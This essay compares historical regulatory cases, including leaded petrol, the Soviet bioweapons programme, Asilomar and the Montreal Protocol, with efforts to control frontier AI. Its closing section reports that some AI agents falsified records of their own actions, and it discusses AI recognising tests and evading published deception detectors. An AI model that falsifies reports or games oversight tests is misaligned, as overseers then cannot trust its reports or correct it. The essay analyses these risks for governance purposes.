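### Fifty years of leaded petrol

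When General Motors began adding lead to petrol, nobody disputed that lead was poisonous, but people disagreed about whether the small amounts in exhaust fumes would harm the public. Needleman and Gee recount this history in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report on late lessons from early warnings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1922 | A chemist warns the US Public Health Service that lead dust will collect in busy streets |
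| 1923 | Leaded petrol goes on sale |
| October 1924 | Five workers at a New Jersey plant that makes the additive die within about a week |
| May 1925 | Scientists and companies debate leaded petrol at a national conference |
| 1926 | A scientific committee finds no good grounds for a ban |
| 1965 | The geochemist Clair Patterson reports that people carry far more lead than is natural |
| December 1973 | The US government orders a gradual reduction |
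| 1986 | Japan becomes the first country to ban leaded petrol completely |
| 2021 | Algeria becomes the last country to stop selling it |

After a 1922 warning about tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, the head of the Public Health Service asked whether General Motors had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration" but had done no experiments. The company then paid a government bureau to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve drafts of the results. The bureau reported no danger to the public, but critics objected that it had tested too few animals for too short a time.

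At the 1925 conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said nobody had shown it to be a public danger. The committee that settled the matter had seven months and studied 252 people, mostly drivers and garage or factory workers. It warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and asked for further research at public expense. The Public Health Service never did this research, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors funded all the studies of the additive.

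Our World in Data attributes the dismissal of the early worries about leaded petrol to a lack of empirical evidence. This is fair for the general public, but the companies that profited from the additive also controlled the research. Their leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless. He later found it in Mexican farmers too. Patterson's studies of Greenland ice and ancient human remains showed that people in the 1960s carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with each other.

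Even a small average effect can matter a lot across a population. Needleman's research in the 1970s associated lead with a loss of about 5 IQ points in children, which the industry dismissed as small. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a 5-point fall raises the share of children below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 percent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1.0 percent. Needleman has a stake in this history, since the industry attacked him personally. But later evidence supports him. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

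The American order of 1973 came 51 years after the first warning, and new evidence was only part of the reason for the change. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so a powerful company now wanted lead out of petrol. Ending the use of leaded petrol worldwide took much longer. *Finally, the end of leaded gas* (Lobet, 2021) describes a partnership of governments, companies and charities that spent 19 years persuading the remaining countries one at a time.

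AI developers also control much of the evidence about their products. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI and Anthropic published damaging findings about their own systems within weeks, which the lead companies never did.

### A treaty that nobody could check

Governments can recognise a danger, agree to ban it and still fail to stop it. The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies.

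The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat as a civilian cover for the work. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Biopreparat's former deputy chief, Ken Alibek, describes research, testing and production at more than forty sites. Historians dispute some of his claims, but not that the programme was enormous.

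The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even inspectors might not have been able to establish a violation, because a factory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons. About half the staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, developed new weapons and the rest worked on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, so inspectors would have seen a lot of real medical work.

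In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biology laboratory. American officials suspected a leak, Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and independent scientists could not investigate there until the 1990s. The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, reached Britain in October 1989, more than 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme existed and ordered it to stop, but *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes historians who say that his order "was, however, not obeyed". Russia denies having such a programme today, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Western officials still have doubts.

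If each of Biopreparat's several thousand employees had had even a small independent chance of revealing the Soviet biological weapons program, one of them would probably have done so long before 1989. Biopreparat reduced that chance by telling most of them very little, and the Soviet state made it dangerous to talk and hard to leave. Governments therefore can't count on a defector to expose a rival's secret AI project.

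The violation did not lead to a catastrophe, because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. The United States also gave up little under the treaty, since it had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. A halt to AI development would require companies and governments to give up something they still want, so they would have more reason to cheat and to suspect each other of cheating.

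### Recombinant DNA and the argument for optimism

Some people draw the opposite lesson from history, arguing that new technologies usually provoke more fear than they deserve, that societies learn to manage the real problems as they appear, and that restrictions delay useful inventions. They see alarm about AI as the latest in a long series of exaggerated fears.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into bacteria that live in the human gut, but postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974, he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. Around 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to keep a few experiments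 off limits and resume the rest with precautions that depended on the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

The feared epidemics never came. American regulators relaxed their rules within a few years, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. James Watson, a discoverer of DNA's structure, later regretted signing the 1974 appeal.

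The optimists are right that people overestimated the danger, but the mistake did fairly little harm. Most of the research stopped for less than a year, and biologists loosened the precautions as they learned more. Someone who sees AI as a similar case could therefore support a short pause with a plan for ending it. Biologists found it easier to hold back than AI companies would. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money that a government could withhold, and few scientists had a product to sell.

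The Asilomar meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda. While its participants discussed accidents, Biopreparat was beginning to use the new genetics to make weapons.

### Counting false alarms

Recombinant DNA is only one case. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, another chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner try to establish how many precautions were unnecessary. They searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They found 88, mostly in the works of a few critics of regulation.

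They then checked each case against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
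| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that a vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned swine flu, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are much rarer than failures to act on real dangers.

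Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had chosen to complain about, so their result of four out of 88, about 5 percent, does not measure how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. Measuring that would require a list of all the precautions regulators had taken, or a random sample of them. Hansen and Tickner's list omits pointless rules that nobody noticed, as well as sensible ones that nobody attacked. It also omits recombinant DNA, probably the optimists' favourite example.

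The result also depends heavily on the definition. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41 percent of the total. The count excludes alarms that never led to regulation, such as the fear of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review treats some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions about exposure as measurements. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and published their full list so that others could try.

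The review is more useful for showing that a reasonable precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. In January 1976, a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919 made twelve soldiers ill at an American army base and killed one of them. The US government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The last pandemic, in 1968, had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could prevent a similar loss, the expected savings exceeded the programme's cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent (135/3,900).

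In 1976, the United States vaccinated about 40 million people against swine flu, but the expected pandemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Health officials feared that they could not then distribute it fast enough. Governments preparing for an AI emergency face a similar choice, because a shutdown they delay until the evidence is clear may come too late.

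### Why the ozone treaty worked

Ozone depletion is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases because a group of critics was still calling it a false alarm in 1994. Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk. Governments had already agreed by 1994 to phase out the main chemicals responsible, under what is probably the most successful environmental treaty.

Midgley, who put lead in petrol, also developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the signal for action to 1974, when two chemists calculated that CFCs would destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later, in September 1987. The protocol at first required them only to halve CFC use, but in 1990 they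 agreed to end that use in rich countries by 2000.

Several conditions made this easier, and advanced AI shares only some of them.

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies made most of the supply | Few developers, but many people can run published models |
| Available substitutes | Other chemicals could do most of the same jobs | Safer systems can replace some uses, but customers want general ability |
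| Trade measures | Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out | Chips offer a way to apply pressure, but no treaty uses it |
| Measurable results | Scientists could detect the gases in the air | Inspectors can find data centres but can't easily tell what they compute |

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so negotiators knew whose cooperation they needed. Advanced AI also has few producers. Five American developers of leading models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, and several Chinese companies train somewhat less capable models. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi publish the weights of some of their models. Closing a CFC factory stops its production, but people can keep running a published model on their own computers even if its developer goes out of business.

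DuPont resisted regulation for years, but it could hope to sell the replacements. An AI company that withdrew its most capable model could sell narrower systems, such as programs that only predict protein shapes. These would probably earn much less, because customers pay for an AI's ability to do many things, which is also what makes it dangerous.

The protocol's trade measures gave countries a reason to join, and control over the supply of advanced chips could do the same for an AI agreement. The United States already restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China, but it does so as a rival. To enforce a joint agreement, the two countries would have to apply the same restrictions to anyone who broke it, including their own companies.

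The greatest difference is in verification. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. By 2019 they had traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down. The scientists could detect the emissions without permission to enter a factory because the gas had spread around the world.

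Nothing similar escapes from a data centre when somebody trains a dangerous AI. Heat and electricity use show that the computers are working, but not whether they are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore face much the same difficulty as at a Soviet vaccine factory, where legal and illegal work looked alike. A large data centre is, however, much harder to hide than a small room in which somebody is growing dangerous bacteria. The White House accord provides for outside auditors, but it is legally unenforceable and covers only the companies that signed.

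### Restraining something that adapts

CFCs and leaded petrol did not change in response to the laws against them. Lead, for example, was as poisonous after the 1973 order as before it. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they can't understand a treaty or plan ways to evade it. Opposition to controls came from people, such as Ethyl's lawyers and Biopreparat's directors, and governments could sue, fine or bargain with them.

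An uncooperative AI could adapt on its own, and Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much trouble even a simple version of this can cause. The company's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and regulators took years to find out. Engineers programmed that software to recognise a test, but a capable AI might learn to do so without anyone intending it. Some of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had already falsified records of their own actions.

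Adaptability can also help people. Developers can retrain an AI to behave differently, which nobody could do with lead, and Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to investigate the attack on their systems. But we can learn little from the success in restraining CFCs about which side would adapt faster. Atmospheric scientists could publish exactly how they had detected the illegal emissions without making the gas harder to find. If researchers publish a test for deceptive AI, developers may train the next model on the paper, which could help that model evade the test.
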